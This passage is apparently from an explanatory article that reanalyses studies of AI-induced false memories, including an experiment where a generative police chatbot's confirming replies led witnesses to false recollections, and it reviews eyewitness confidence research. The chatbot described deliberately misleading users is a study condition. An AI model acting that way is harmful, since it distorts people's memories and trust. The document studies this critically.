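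The results are more consistent on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the image experiment, people who watched videos of edited pictures were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The same happened in *The AI Memory Gap* for ideas from mixed work, although people had become less confident overall. *Slip Through the Chat* found lower confidence in true memories, which would also narrow the difference unless confidence in false memories fell just as far. A person's confidence can therefore become a worse guide to which of their memories to believe, whether average confidence rises or falls.

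## What the confidence scores measure, and how firm the rise is

A participant who has no false memories has no confidence in them to report. Researchers averaging a group's confidence in its false memories must decide how to treat that person, and their decision can make confidence appear to rise even if no participant is more confident.

Suppose two groups of ten people take a memory test. Four people in the first group and eight in the second make a mistake, and all of them rate their confidence in it at 5. If the researchers leave out everyone who made no mistakes, the average confidence is 5 in both groups. If they enter those people as zero, the averages are 2 and 4, and the second group looks twice as confident as the first.

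The MIT chatbot study used zeros in this way. The image experiment probably did too, though this is an inference from its published figures.

### Zeros in the chatbot study

Chan and colleagues calculated the confidence score by subtracting 4, the midpoint of the answer scale, from each false answer, so every false memory scored 1, 2 or 3. The control group averaged 0.475, less than half the lowest score a false memory could get, so the average must include people with no false memories, entered as zero. At least 23 of the 50 people in the control group had none, because the group had only 27 false memories in total.

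The generative chatbot group's score of 1.02, about twice the control group's, therefore reflects both how many people had a false memory and how sure those people were. The published means and standard deviations (which measure how widely scores spread around the mean) are enough to roughly separate the two.

Zeros add nothing to a sum of scores or to a sum of squared scores. Dividing the average squared score by the average score therefore cancels them out, and gives the highest possible average among the people who did have a false memory. For the control group, the average squared score is 0.738² + 0.475² = 0.770, and 0.770 ÷ 0.475 = 1.62. There is also a lowest possible average, because any score *x* between 1 and 3 satisfies *x*² ≤ 4*x* − 3. For the control group this works out at 3 ÷ (4 − 1.62) = 1.26. The same calculation for all four groups gives:

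| Group, same day | Published score | Average among people with a false memory | Share of people with a false memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 0.475 | 1.26 to 1.62 | 29% to 38% |
| Survey | 0.838 | 1.16 to 1.40 | 60% to 72% |
| Scripted chatbot | 0.811 | 1.20 to 1.50 | 54% to 68% |
| Generative chatbot | 1.02 | 1.20 to 1.50 | 68% to 85% |

Among people with a false memory, those who had talked to the generative chatbot were at most about a fifth more confident than those in the control group, and may have been slightly less confident. The doubling in confidence scores comes mostly, and perhaps entirely, from more people having a false memory.

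Everyone had some true memories, so the average confidence in them contains no zeros and would not be expected to rise with the number of errors. The contrast between rising confidence in false memories and steady confidence in true ones is therefore at least partly a result of the scoring. Participants also did not hold their false memories very firmly. Even in the generative chatbot group, confidence in them averaged no more than 1.5 out of 3, compared with 2.26 for true memories, so confidence was still of some use for telling the two apart.

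The results a week later have the same problem. The control group's score rose, but so did its number of false answers. Confidence in true memories fell in all four groups over the same week, so it would be strange if people had become more confident in their false ones. A simpler explanation is that more people in the control group now had a false memory, so its score included fewer zeros.

The same calculation greatly weakens what looked like the best evidence that the generative chatbot's feedback had affected confidence, which was its lead over the scripted chatbot after a week. For people with false memories, the calculation gives an average between 1.25 and 1.59 in the generative chatbot group and between 1.18 and 1.46 in the scripted chatbot group, and these ranges overlap considerably.

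The published standard errors imply that the first-day averages cover only 44 people in the control group and 47 or 48 in each of the other groups. Chan and colleagues do not explain who is missing. Their raw data is public, so anyone could resolve this by averaging only the people who had a false memory.

### Did the image experiment do the same?

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, the researchers do not explain how they treated people with no false memories. Such people must have been rarer than in the chatbot study, because there were 12 questions on which to go wrong instead of five. The averages and spreads of the error counts suggest that there were about seven in the control group, seven in the group that watched videos of unedited images, and one in each of the other two groups. (This assumes that error rates vary smoothly from person to person, following what statisticians call a beta-binomial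 distribution.)

The researchers seem to have kept the 16 or so people with no false memories in the analysis. They used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the participants by confidence and compares the groups' average ranks. The overall result and the results for pairs of groups come from the same ranking, so they are linked in a way that depends on the number of people in each group. With all 200 people included, the published P-values for pairs imply an overall test statistic of 8.59, and the researchers report 8.58. Without the people who had no false memories, the same P-values would imply about 8.79. Those people therefore apparently received a confidence value, for which the same team had used zero in the chatbot study.

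The spread of the ratings also suggests that the averages include some zeros. Standard deviations were 2.04 in the control group and 2.22 for videos of unedited images, but only 1.09 for edited images and 1.45 for videos of edited images. A few zeros among ratings of around 5 would widen the spread in just the two groups that made the fewest errors. Another possible reason is that people with only one or two errors have fewer ratings to average, so their personal averages vary more. That probably contributes, but it doesn't fit very well, because people who watched videos of unedited images made more errors than the control group and still had a wider spread.

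The participants' ranks also hint that a handful of extremely low values pulled down the control group's average. The edited images group's average rating was half a point higher than the control group's, but the P-values imply that its members ranked only two or three places higher, on average, among 200 people. The group that watched videos of edited images had an average rating a further 0.4 points higher, and its members ranked about 26 places higher again. A few extremely low values in the control group would explain this, because they lower an average a lot but have much less effect on ranks.

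If the estimated number of people with perfect scores is right and the researchers entered them as zero, the averages among people who made at least one error look quite different:

| Group | Published average | Estimated people with no errors | Average without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited images (control) | 4.54 | 7 of 49 | 5.29 |
| Videos of unedited images | 4.38 | 7 of 50 | 5.10 |
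| Edited images | 5.03 | 1 of 51 | 5.13 |
| Videos of edited images | 5.41 | 1 of 50 | 5.52 |

(The abstract has 50 people in every group, but the published averages only work out with 49 in the control group and 51 in the edited images group.)

The 1.19-fold increase reported in the abstract of the published *Synthetic Human Memories* would shrink to about 1.04-fold. Re-ranking the remaining 184 people gives a P-value of about 0.09 overall and about 0.13 for the comparison between the control group and the group that saw videos of edited images, so neither result is significant.

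Only the difference between edited images and videos of edited images would survive. Almost everyone in those two groups made at least one error, so zeros hardly affect the comparison, and its P-value would be about 0.01 before any correction for multiple comparisons. This finding is narrower than the one in the headlines. People misled by a video of an edited picture were surer of their mistakes than people misled by the edited picture, but neither group was clearly surer than people who had made mistakes without seeing any edits.

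The gap between confidence in right and wrong answers would also be smaller in the control group, about 0.26 points instead of the 0.79 estimated from the published averages. In the group that watched videos of edited images, it would still be about zero. The edits would then have removed a weak signal of whether an answer was right, instead of a fairly useful one.

This analysis is based on summary figures, and the estimate of seven people could easily be off by a few. The researchers also checked the 12 unedited pictures and found that confidence in false memories was the same in all four groups. But errors on those pictures were equally common in every group, so each group would have had about the same number of zeros, and the check does not help settle the question.

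### The weighted score

The researchers' weighted score, which adds confidence in right answers and subtracts confidence in wrong ones, averaged 32.1 in the control group and 3.0 in the group that watched videos of edited images. The four groups' scores differed significantly (P = 1.3 × 10⁻⁸).

Almost all of the fall in this score comes from people changing their answers, so it is not strong evidence about confidence. The score does avoid the problem with zeros, because people with no false memories have nothing to subtract.

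The group averages show roughly how much each change contributed:

| Change from control to videos of edited images | Calculation | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer right answers | (7.94 − 5.26) × 5.33 | 14.3 |
| More wrong answers | (4.64 − 2.27) × 4.54 | 10.8 |
| More confidence in wrong answers | 4.64 × (5.41 − 4.54) | 4.1 |

These add up to slightly more than the actual fall of 29.0 because confidence in right answers rose by a tiny amount. Here the higher confidence in wrong answers accounts for 14% of the fall, but that share depends on the order of the calculation. If confidence is raised first, while the number of wrong answers is still 2.27, it accounts for only 2.0 points, or 7%. Neither order is more correct, so the share is best given as a range of 7% to 14%. The range would be about 2% to 4% if the published averages include zeros in the way estimated above.

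Another way to see this is to imagine that everybody had rated every answer at 5.33, right or wrong. The score would still have fallen from about 30 to about 3. (The researchers also misread their check for normality, taking P-values below 0.05 as a sign that the scores followed a bell curve when they suggest the opposite. With about 50 people in each group and an effect this large, it hardly matters.)

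### How strong the statistical evidence is

Even if the published averages are accurate, the evidence for a rise in confidence is modest. For some other outcomes, the researchers quoted a stricter threshold of 0.0071 (0.05 divided by seven), and the overall confidence result (P = 0.0354) would be far from meeting it.

Four groups make six pairs, and testing all six increases the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The researchers say in their methods section that they chose the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every P-value by the number of comparisons. They name the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction in their results. But the P-values they published for pairs of groups agree with the overall test only if they are uncorrected. The same is true of the P-values for false memories and right answers.

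| Videos of edited images compared with | Published P-value | After Benjamini–Hochberg | After Bonferroni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited images (control) | 0.0139 | 0.045 | 0.083 |
| Videos of unedited images | 0.0150 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Edited images | 0.0235 | 0.047 | 0.141 |

All three differences just pass the usual threshold of 0.05 with the milder correction, and none passes with the stricter one. The evidence for an increase in the number of false memories is much stronger. The P-value for the control group against videos of edited images was about 0.00000008, so that difference would remain significant under any reasonable correction.

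In the researchers' favour, confidence was part of the second of their four research questions, not something they found after trying dozens of outcomes, and the chatbot study had given them reason to expect a rise. Bonferroni is also a harsh correction when the comparisons overlap as much as these do. A reader who trusts the published averages could fairly call the result suggestive. But the problem with zeros is more serious, because a larger sample would not solve it, even though it would lower the P-value.

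### Twelve pictures, a few minutes and no hand-made edits

Only 12 pictures had an edited version. This matters for confidence in a way that it doesn't for the number of errors, because each group's average confidence covers only the pictures it got wrong, and the groups got different pictures wrong. People in the control group would mostly have made errors about details that were hard to notice, so they had little reason to feel sure. An edit can also cause errors about conspicuous details, such as a person's face, and people may feel surer about faces whether they are right or wrong. Average confidence in errors would then rise because the errors were about different pictures.

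False memories increased for daily life, news and documentary pictures alike, which supports the result for the number of errors even though the set of pictures is small. But the researchers did not break down confidence by type of picture. A better analysis would compare confidence among people who got the same question wrong after seeing different versions of the picture. It would use individual answers, allow for differences between people and between pictures, and not need zeros.

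The test also came only minutes after the pictures. The researchers list brief exposure as a limitation and expect that repeated exposure would strengthen the effect. Their best support for a lasting effect is the chatbot study, where false answers were as common after a week as on the first day. But those participants had watched one robbery and then answered questions about it, whereas people in the image experiment had seen 24 unrelated pictures for a few seconds each. The image participants could forget the original, the edited version or both, and nobody knows which they would forget first or whether their confidence would fade too.

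The researchers also didn't compare AI edits with edits made by hand. A skilled person with ordinary software could also change a bride's expression, and the result might mislead people just as well. Psychologists were using doctored photographs long before generative AI. In *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Lies* (2002), Kimberley Wade and colleagues used a fake childhood photograph and guided imagery exercises over three interviews, and half of the participants developed complete or partial false memories. So the image experiment gives no reason to think that AI edits affect memory or confidence more than manual edits do. The researchers make a good argument that AI matters because of scale, since phones and apps now make such edits automatically. That argument requires only that AI edits work as well as manual ones.

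### Altered memories or altered answers

A wrong answer about the original picture does not necessarily mean that the memory of it has changed. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza made this argument against the whole line of misinformation research in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* (1985). Someone who never noticed the stop sign in the traffic slides may accept a text that mentions a yield sign, and someone who remembers both signs may trust the text more than their own memory. Both people choose the yield sign, which lowers the misled group's accuracy even though no memory of a stop sign has been damaged.

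McCloskey and Zaragoza proposed a different test, which for the traffic slides would offer a choice between the stop sign and a third sign that appeared in neither the slides nor the text. If the misleading text had erased memories of the stop sign, misled people should do worse on this test too. In McCloskey and Zaragoza's own experiments, misled people did about as well as those who weren't misled.

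The image experiment had no test of this kind. For a picture with a replaced background, the researchers could have shown the original background next to a third one that nobody had seen. If people in the edited groups had picked the original as often as the control group did, the memory would still have been there. People may also never have noticed the original detail, since even the control group answered wrongly or "unsure" about a third of the time after two viewings.

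Participants probably did not deliberately decide to trust the newer picture. The questions were about the original, and anyone who knew they had no memory of it could have answered "unsure", but people who had seen edited pictures did so no more often than the control group. This does not rule out that they remembered the edited picture accurately and mistook it for the original.

The confidence ratings cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. A person who clearly remembers the edited bride but has lost track of which picture she was in could be as sure as a person whose memory of the original bride has changed. Both would give the same wrong answer, but only the first might correct it if shown the two pictures side by side.

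## Why people become sure of details they never saw

People judge whether a memory is accurate by how vivid it is, how easily it comes to mind and whether anything else they remember contradicts it, because the event is over and they can't check the memory against it directly. These clues are usually reliable. Someone who studied a face for a full minute, for example, tends to remember it vividly, quickly and correctly. But something a person saw later, such as an edited picture, can also produce a memory with these qualities, and the person will then feel sure of it for what would normally be good reasons.

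Most of the evidence comes from experiments that used written misinformation about slides or films, many of them decades before generative AI.

### Working out where a detail came from

The most widely used account of these mistakes is source monitoring, which Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out in a 1993 review. *Confidence-Accuracy Resolution in the Misinformation Paradigm* (Horry, Colton and Williamson, 2014) illustrates it with a person who sees a hammer and later reads that the tool was a wrench. The memory of the hammer may include its colour, its shape and its place in the scene, while the memory of the wrench may include the typeface of the word. A person who recalls the typeface can work out that the wrench came from the text, which isn't possible for someone who recalls only that there was a wrench.

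In Johnson and colleagues' account, people usually infer the source of a memory from whatever details they remember. Such an inference can be both confident and wrong. A popular article, BBC Science Focus' *AI has probably already faked one of your memories*, instead describes the source as a tag on the memory that fades sooner than the rest. Its example is two clips of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, a real one of them dancing to "YMCA" at a New Year's Eve party and an AI-generated scene from *Breaking Bad*. The tag description is slightly misleading because a missing tag would only leave a person unsure of the source.

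People often don't work out where a memory came from unless something prompts them. Lindsay and Johnson showed this in a 1989 experiment that Horry and colleagues summarise. Participants looked at a picture of a cluttered office and read a description that got several details wrong. Half of them then said whether each item on a list had been in the picture, and they wrongly placed 66% of the items there. The other half said where they had come across each item, and their error rate was 32%, about the same as the 30% among people who had read no misinformation. Both groups had seen and read the same things, so many people in the first group must have remembered enough to reject the false details but not used what they remembered.

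Horry and colleagues extend this account to confidence. A person who recalls seeing a detail in the event will be very sure of it, and one who recalls reading it will be doubtful or look for another answer. A person who recalls neither will be surer the more easily the detail comes to mind. Someone can be sure of a false detail either because they wrongly connect it with the original scene or because it came to mind easily.

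### Quick answers and filled gaps

In *Creating new memories that are quickly accessed and confidently held*, Loftus, Donders and colleagues (1989) timed people's answers to test whether they hesitate before choosing a false detail, as they probably would if they first weighed it against a true one. In the first of two experiments, 204 students watched slides of a man who comes to an office to repair a chair and steals $20 and a calculator. They then read an account of the slides, which the researchers said a professor had written after watching them very carefully. The account got two of four important details wrong, for example by calling a hammer a screwdriver, and described the other two neutrally ("a tool").

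In the standard test, students chose between the original detail and the false one. They chose correctly for 68% of the neutral details and 32% of the details they had been misled about. On neutral details, they were faster and more confident when they were right. On misled details, they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and faster when they were wrong. In a second experiment, 338 students saw fewer slides for longer and read the errors in three different texts. They chose correctly for 74% of the neutral details and 43% of the misled ones, and were now more confident overall about the misled details than the neutral ones.

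The text may have changed students' answers without changing their memory of the hammer. Suppose each student either remembered a detail or guessed between the two options. A score of 68% then means that 36% remembered it and half of the other 64% guessed correctly. If everyone who would have guessed followed the text instead, the score would drop to 36%, which is close to the actual 32%. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 48%, compared with an actual 43%. Filling gaps in memory could therefore explain most of the effect, but only if nearly everyone with a gap followed the text.

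Loftus and colleagues also lean towards this explanation, though they could not rule out changes to the original memory. The explanation accounts well for the students' confidence, because a student who would otherwise have guessed, and known it was a guess, now remembered a screwdriver and had no reason to doubt it.

Other students took the test that McCloskey and Zaragoza had proposed, choosing between the hammer and a third tool that their text had not mentioned. Misled students were as accurate as the others, and they were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but they took longer to answer. The misinformation had affected them in some way, but it made confidence an unreliable guide to accuracy only when the false detail was one of the choices.

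### Repetition and approval

A detail comes to mind more easily after someone has encountered it several times. In Maria Zaragoza and Karen Mitchell's *Repeated Exposure to Suggestion and the Creation of False Memories* (1996), people watched a video of a burglary and then answered questions containing false suggestions, some of which were repeated. Repetition made people more likely to claim, with high confidence, that they remembered the suggested events from the video.

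Repeating a false detail might mislead people because the detail feels familiar or because several people seem to vouch for it. Jeffrey Foster and colleagues tested these explanations separately in 2012. Participants watched an electrician steal from a client's house and then read three witness reports. Each false detail appeared in one report or in all three, and the reports came from either one witness or three. Repetition reduced accuracy, but the number of witnesses made no difference.

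O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase…*, got the same result with a different film and 267 participants. Accuracy on details participants had been misled about was 56% after one exposure to the misinformation and 46% after three. It was 49% when the misinformation came from one witness and 52% when it came from three, a difference that could easily be chance. When they replaced the written reports with filmed interviews, repetition had a smaller effect, which was not significant in one of their two comparisons.

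Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the written version, accuracy on neutral details rose with confidence, but accuracy on misled details stayed near 50% at every rating. In the filmed version, accuracy on misled details was clearly better only at the highest rating. O'Donnell and colleagues did not test whether repetition itself weakened the link between confidence and accuracy, so the evidence that repetition raises confidence comes mainly from Zaragoza and Mitchell.

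Varying the form of repeated suggestions may matter too. In another experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza, people encountered the same false suggestions three times, either in one form or in a mixture of print, audio and video. The mixture produced more source errors. Someone who sees an edited photograph, a video made from it and a caption describing it might be similarly prone to these errors, though nobody has tested this with AI-generated material.

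Another person's approval can also make people surer. In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Zaragoza and colleagues showed people a film clip and then made them invent answers to questions about things that had not happened in it. The interviewer told them that some of their inventions were correct and reacted neutrally to the rest. A week later, people were more likely to remember the approved inventions than the others as part of the film, and they were more confident in those false memories. The police chatbot's confirming replies closely resemble the interviewer's, but the confidence scores from the chatbot experiment do not show that the replies made anyone surer. The image experiment involved no approval of this kind.

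### Confidence in the popular answer

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, offers a more general explanation of why confident people are usually, but not always, right. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), he found that people are surest of answers that most other people also give. The majority is right about most questions, so confidence usually goes with accuracy. But some questions mislead most people, such as whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and on these the people who are wrong tend to be surer than the people who are right.

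According to Koriat, a person thinks of several considerations and chooses the answer that most of them support. The more the considerations agree, the surer the person feels. People draw on much the same experiences, so similar considerations occur to them. Suppose everyone thinks of five, and each has a 70% chance of supporting the wrong answer. About 84% of people will then answer wrongly, and on average 77% of their considerations will support their answer. Among people who answer correctly, the average will be 64%. Most of them will have a majority of only three to two, so they will feel less sure.

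An edited picture could make an ordinary question misleading by giving many people the same reason to choose the wrong answer. In the group that watched videos of edited pictures, 47% of definite answers were wrong. Koriat's account predicts about equal confidence in right and wrong answers when the considerations for each are almost evenly balanced, as they were here, and the published averages show this. The match is only rough, because his account applies to each question separately and the averages cover 12 questions.

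### One edited photograph, step by step

To illustrate these mechanisms together, suppose the bride looks serious in the original wedding photograph and smiles in the edited version.

1. A participant looks at the original for about five seconds. They take in the wedding and the white dress, but perhaps not the bride's expression.
2. After the game of Pac-Man, they see the edited version. They already know the scene, so they may have more attention to spare for the bride's face. They now have a fresh memory of a smile, in the same dress and the same setting as before.
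3. The test masks the face and asks whether the bride was smiling in the original. A smile comes to mind immediately. The participant could try to work out which version it came from, but has little to go on. In the example of the hammer and the wrench, one memory came from a scene and the other from a printed word. Here both come from photographs that are almost identical and that appeared minutes apart.
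4. The participant agrees that she was smiling and rates their confidence. The smile is vivid and came to mind easily. If they never noticed the serious face, nothing contradicts it either, so they have every reason to feel "very confident".

A participant who did notice the serious face would have two conflicting memories. They might realise the picture had changed, or choose one version without much confidence. So the group's average confidence would depend on how many people had noticed the original detail.

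Video could strengthen all of these clues. A five-second clip may show the bride's smile forming and her head turning, which gives the viewer more to remember vividly. Seeing the smile in frame after frame might also make it easier to recall, as repetition does. A smile that stays consistent as the bride moves may seem harder to doubt than one in a still picture.

But movement could also help people notice their mistake, because the originals never moved. Anyone who remembers the bride turning her head has good reason to think the smile came from the second set. This clue doesn't seem to have helped much, because people were surer of their errors after videos of edited pictures than after edited stills, even allowing for the problem with zeros. Videos of unedited pictures did not raise confidence, so movement alone is not enough.

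The MIT experiment did not test which of these mechanisms was responsible. The researchers could have done so by asking participants where they had seen each detail, or by measuring how quickly they answered.

### Why misinformation does not always spoil confidence

Results differ on how badly written misinformation affects resolution. Many of the experiments measure resolution with gamma, which compares each of a person's right answers with each of their wrong ones, leaving out pairs with equal confidence. Gamma is the share of the remaining pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong answer did. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

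Higham, Luna and Bloomfield, in *Trace-Strength and Source-Monitoring Accounts of Accuracy and Metacognitive Resolution* (2011), review the results in which confidence tracked accuracy least. In one experiment by Tomes and Katz, gamma was 0.61 for details without misinformation and 0.05 for misled details. In a 1994 experiment by Weingardt, Leonesio and Loftus, higher confidence in misled details went with slightly lower accuracy. People were right more than 60% of the time when they gave these details a rating of 50%, meaning a pure guess, but only about half the time when they gave ratings of 70%, 90% or 100%.

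None of these researchers had warned participants that they had received false information. Higham and colleagues warned theirs before the slides and again before the test, and told them that 15 of the 30 questions were about misled details. Misinformation still reduced accuracy from 77% to 67%, but gamma was above 0.5 for both kinds of detail. With only 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in gamma between the two. A second experiment, with 40 people warned only before the test, showed the same pattern. Accuracy was 72% without misinformation and 57% with it, and resolution was about equally good for both.

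The second experiment also tested whether confidence reflects only memory strength. For details without misinformation, the text repeated what the slides had shown, so people encountered the correct version twice. If confidence depended only on memory strength, it should have tracked accuracy much better for these details than for those with misinformation, but it didn't. Higham and colleagues take this as evidence that people who know about the misinformation rely on what they remember about a detail's source.

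Horry and colleagues reasoned that a warning would help only while people could still remember where a detail came from. They showed 77 people a four-minute film in which a thief posing as a gas installer robs an elderly man. Participants then read an account with 16 false details, such as a leather chair in place of a wooden rocking chair. Seven minutes or a week later, they all received a warning about the false details, then immediately answered 32 questions and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%.

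| Experiment | Warning | Gamma, no misinformation | Gamma, misled details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomes and Katz, same session | No | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Bonham and González-Vallejo, same session | No | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| Horry and colleagues, after seven minutes | Yes | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Horry and colleagues, after a week | Yes | 0.71 | 0.27 |

For misled details, the right answer had the higher confidence in about 82% of the pairs after seven minutes, but in only about 64% after a week. People gave the false detail in 22% of answers after seven minutes and 26% after a week, a difference that was not significant. The delay therefore made confidence a much worse guide to accuracy without clearly making people accept more misinformation. People made more wrong guesses after a week, but confidence was still a worse guide when the researchers allowed for the lower accuracy.

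In a follow-up with 42 people, Horry and colleagues asked whether each detail came from the film, the text, both or neither. People recognised about as many details after a week as after seven minutes, but the share of recognised details they traced to the correct source fell from 58% to 38%. This supports the explanation that people can remember a detail but forget where it came from, although the delay could also have affected how they guessed or how easily they recalled things.

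The image experiment tested people within minutes, when they might still have remembered which version a detail came from. But that memory helps only if they try to recall the source, and telling them that some pictures are "filtered" is a much weaker prompt to do so than telling them that the second set contains errors. Misinformation can also make people less confident, as the misleading chatbot did in *Slip Through the Chat*.

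### Attempts to make confidence useful again

Warnings work best when people get them before the misinformation, because they can then spot errors as they read. *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence* (Higham, Blank and Luna, 2017) cites a meta-analysis which found that warnings given afterwards cut the misinformation effect to less than half its usual size on average, though their success varied widely. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (2026) found that warning people before a recognition test reduced their acceptance of false details.

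Higham and colleagues' 2017 experiments may help explain the variation. They showed 48 students slides of a staged murder, each followed by a short text with one false detail. Before the test, everyone read that the texts contained errors. Half of the students also got a specific warning: questions about details the texts had gotten wrong were printed in red, and the other questions in green. Misinformation reduced accuracy only among students who had just the general warning.

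Its effect on confidence is less clear. Students rated their answers from 50% to 100%:

| Warning | Wrong answers, misled details | Wrong answers, other details | All right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 65% | 54% | 80% |
| Specific | 67% | 68% | 83% |

With the specific warning, students were no less sure of their wrong answers about misled details, but they were surer of their other wrong answers, so confidence in the two kinds of error became equal. Higham and colleagues conclude from this that the warning removed misinformation's effect on confidence. They acknowledge in a footnote that confidence in errors about misled details didn't fall, and suggest that the warning made students give higher ratings in general, which could have hidden a real fall. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the averages.

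Better evidence comes from the misled details where students noticed no conflict between slide and text, about 62% of the total. Students given only a general warning did worse than chance on these and were about as confident when wrong as when right, while those given the specific warning were still significantly more confident when right. When students did notice a conflict, they were right more often than on details with no misinformation.

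A second experiment asked 44 students to recall details instead of choosing between two options. The specific warning again removed the effect of misinformation on errors. Neither group was significantly more confident in wrong answers about misled details than in wrong answers about other details, so there was little extra confidence for the warning to reduce. The AI label in the image experiment did not prevent false memories, but it was at best a general warning.

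Asking people where a detail came from can prevent some of the errors that a warning would, as Lindsay and Johnson's office experiment showed, but it becomes less reliable with time. In Horry and colleagues' follow-up, people who had both a warning and a source question still placed 34% of misled details in the film, or in both the film and the text, after seven minutes, and 50% after a week. Horry and colleagues collected confidence ratings but did not report them, so the follow-up does not show whether source questions make people less sure of the errors that remain.

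Another approach is to let people hold back answers they doubt. In their main experiment, Horry and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the only witness in court and to choose which answers they would testify to. For details they had been given misinformation about, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 81% of the answers they chose to testify to. For details without misinformation, the figure rose from 71% to 95%. People could therefore use their doubts to remove some of the false details, but not all.

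People may still believe false details after a full explanation. Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed 373 people a video, gave some of them misinformation about it and later told some participants the truth about the experiment. In interviews about a week later, some who had heard the truth still endorsed the false details.

Recalling an event before encountering misinformation has mixed effects. Horry and colleagues cite evidence that giving a detailed account soon after an event slows forgetting and protects witnesses from later misinformation. But answering specific questions can make people more likely to accept false details afterwards. One explanation is that the questions draw attention to certain details, so people take more notice when a later text gives a false version of them. In *The forward effects of testing on eyewitness memory*, Gordon and Thomas (2017) gave some participants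 a second task while they read, which left them less attention for the text. The early questions then no longer made them more likely to report misinformation.

A warning can also prevent this side effect if it comes soon enough. In three experiments, a warning shortly after the misinformation protected people even when they took the final test 48 hours later, but a warning given 48 hours after the misinformation did not. Only the early warning preserved the link between confidence and accuracy.

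## What police line-ups and wrongful convictions show about witness confidence

Timing matters for witnesses to real crimes too. Someone who picks a suspect out of a fairly run line-up and is immediately sure is usually right. The same person's certainty in court a year later is much weaker evidence, because the police, the press and the lawyers have had a year to strengthen it. Psychologists largely agree on this, but they disagree about how often real witnesses reach their first line-up before anything has altered their memory.

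### Two witnesses who became certain

In 1985 Jennifer Thompson confidently told a jury that Ronald Cotton was the man who had raped her. The jury convicted him, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) describes how she first chose him from a set of police photographs. She hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." The police encouraged her to believe she had chosen correctly, and her confidence grew. By 2000, when she wrote about the case in the *New York Times*, she remembered having been completely confident when she looked at the photographs.

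The MIT researchers cite the similar case of Steve Titus, which Loftus described in a 2013 TED talk. In 1980 police near Seattle stopped Titus because his car resembled one that a rapist had driven. They put his photograph in a line-up, and the victim said his was the closest match. But in court she said she was absolutely positive, and the jury convicted him. A newspaper reporter then helped trace another man, who confessed, and a judge freed Titus. He had lost his job and his fiancée, and he died of a heart attack at 35, days before his lawsuit against the police was due in court.

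A witness who calls a photograph the "closest" is only comparing it with the other photographs. The witness could truthfully say this about an innocent man who looked more like the attacker than the other men did.

### Five conditions for a fair test

Wixted and Wells, two psychologists who study eyewitnesses, think many American courts are wrong to respond to cases like Cotton's by telling juries to distrust a witness's confidence in general. Thompson's confidence was a good guide when she first saw the photographs, because it was low and she was wrong. The mistake was to ignore her early doubt and rely on her confidence at the trial.

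Wixted and Wells set out five conditions for what they call a "pristine" line-up:

1. It contains only one suspect. The others, usually at least five, are fillers, meaning people the police know to be innocent. A witness who guesses will probably land on a filler, and the police will know that the choice is wrong. Every photograph Thompson first saw was of a suspect, so she could not make a choice that the police would recognise as a mistake.
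2. The suspect does not stand out. If the witness described a tall man with a moustache, all the fillers should be tall men with moustaches. Adding people who look nothing like the offender can even make witnesses surer of an innocent person who does.
3. The officer warns the witness that the offender may not be there.
4. The officer does not know which person is the suspect.
5. The witness says how sure they are immediately after choosing.

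An experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001) shows why the fourth condition matters even when officers mean well. People playing officers followed a script, and the researchers led some of them to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, although he was never in the line-up. Witnesses who chose the person in that position were much more confident if the officer expected that choice. All the officers believed they had given no sign of approval, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none.

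Confidence also seems like a poor guide to accuracy partly because of how researchers used to measure the link. Early studies correlated confidence with accuracy across all witnesses, including those who picked nobody, and generally found correlations between 0 and 0.20. In 1995 Sporer and colleagues combined the results for witnesses who did pick someone and found a correlation of 0.41, which is fairly large. A year later, Juslin and colleagues showed that the correlation can be low even when calibration is perfect. Ruth, who was 70% sure of every answer and right about 70% of them, is the extreme case.

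A court wants to know how often witnesses with a given level of confidence are right when they identify a suspect. In experiments with staged crimes and pristine line-ups, highly confident witnesses are often right more than 95% of the time. Low confidence is a sign that the witness may be wrong, whatever procedure is used.

### The Houston field study

People in staged-crime experiments know that nobody will go to prison because of their choice. *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups* (Wixted, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) examined whether real witnesses perform as well, using 348 photo line-ups that the Houston police robbery division ran in 2013. Each had one suspect and five fillers, the suspect was a stranger to the witness, and the officer running the line-up did not know who the suspect was.

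Witnesses picked the suspect in 114 line-ups, a filler in 104 and nobody in 130. Nearly half of all picks were therefore certain to be wrong, but most of the witnesses who picked a filler had little confidence in their choice. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) gives the counts at each level of confidence, and the table combines them for two ways of presenting the photographs.

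| Confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Estimated share of picked suspects who were guilty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 71 | 17 | 97% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 87% |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 64% |

Nobody knows for certain which suspects were guilty, so Wixted and colleagues used confident picks of fillers to estimate how many of the confidently picked suspects were innocent. Witnesses confidently picked a filler 17 times, and each line-up had five fillers, which makes 3.4 picks per filler position. If witnesses who are guessing choose the suspect as often as any one filler, about 3.4 confident guesses also landed on suspects. Assuming that half of all the suspects were guilty, about half of those guesses landed on a guilty person by luck. That leaves about two innocent people among the 71 confidently picked suspects, which gives the 97%.

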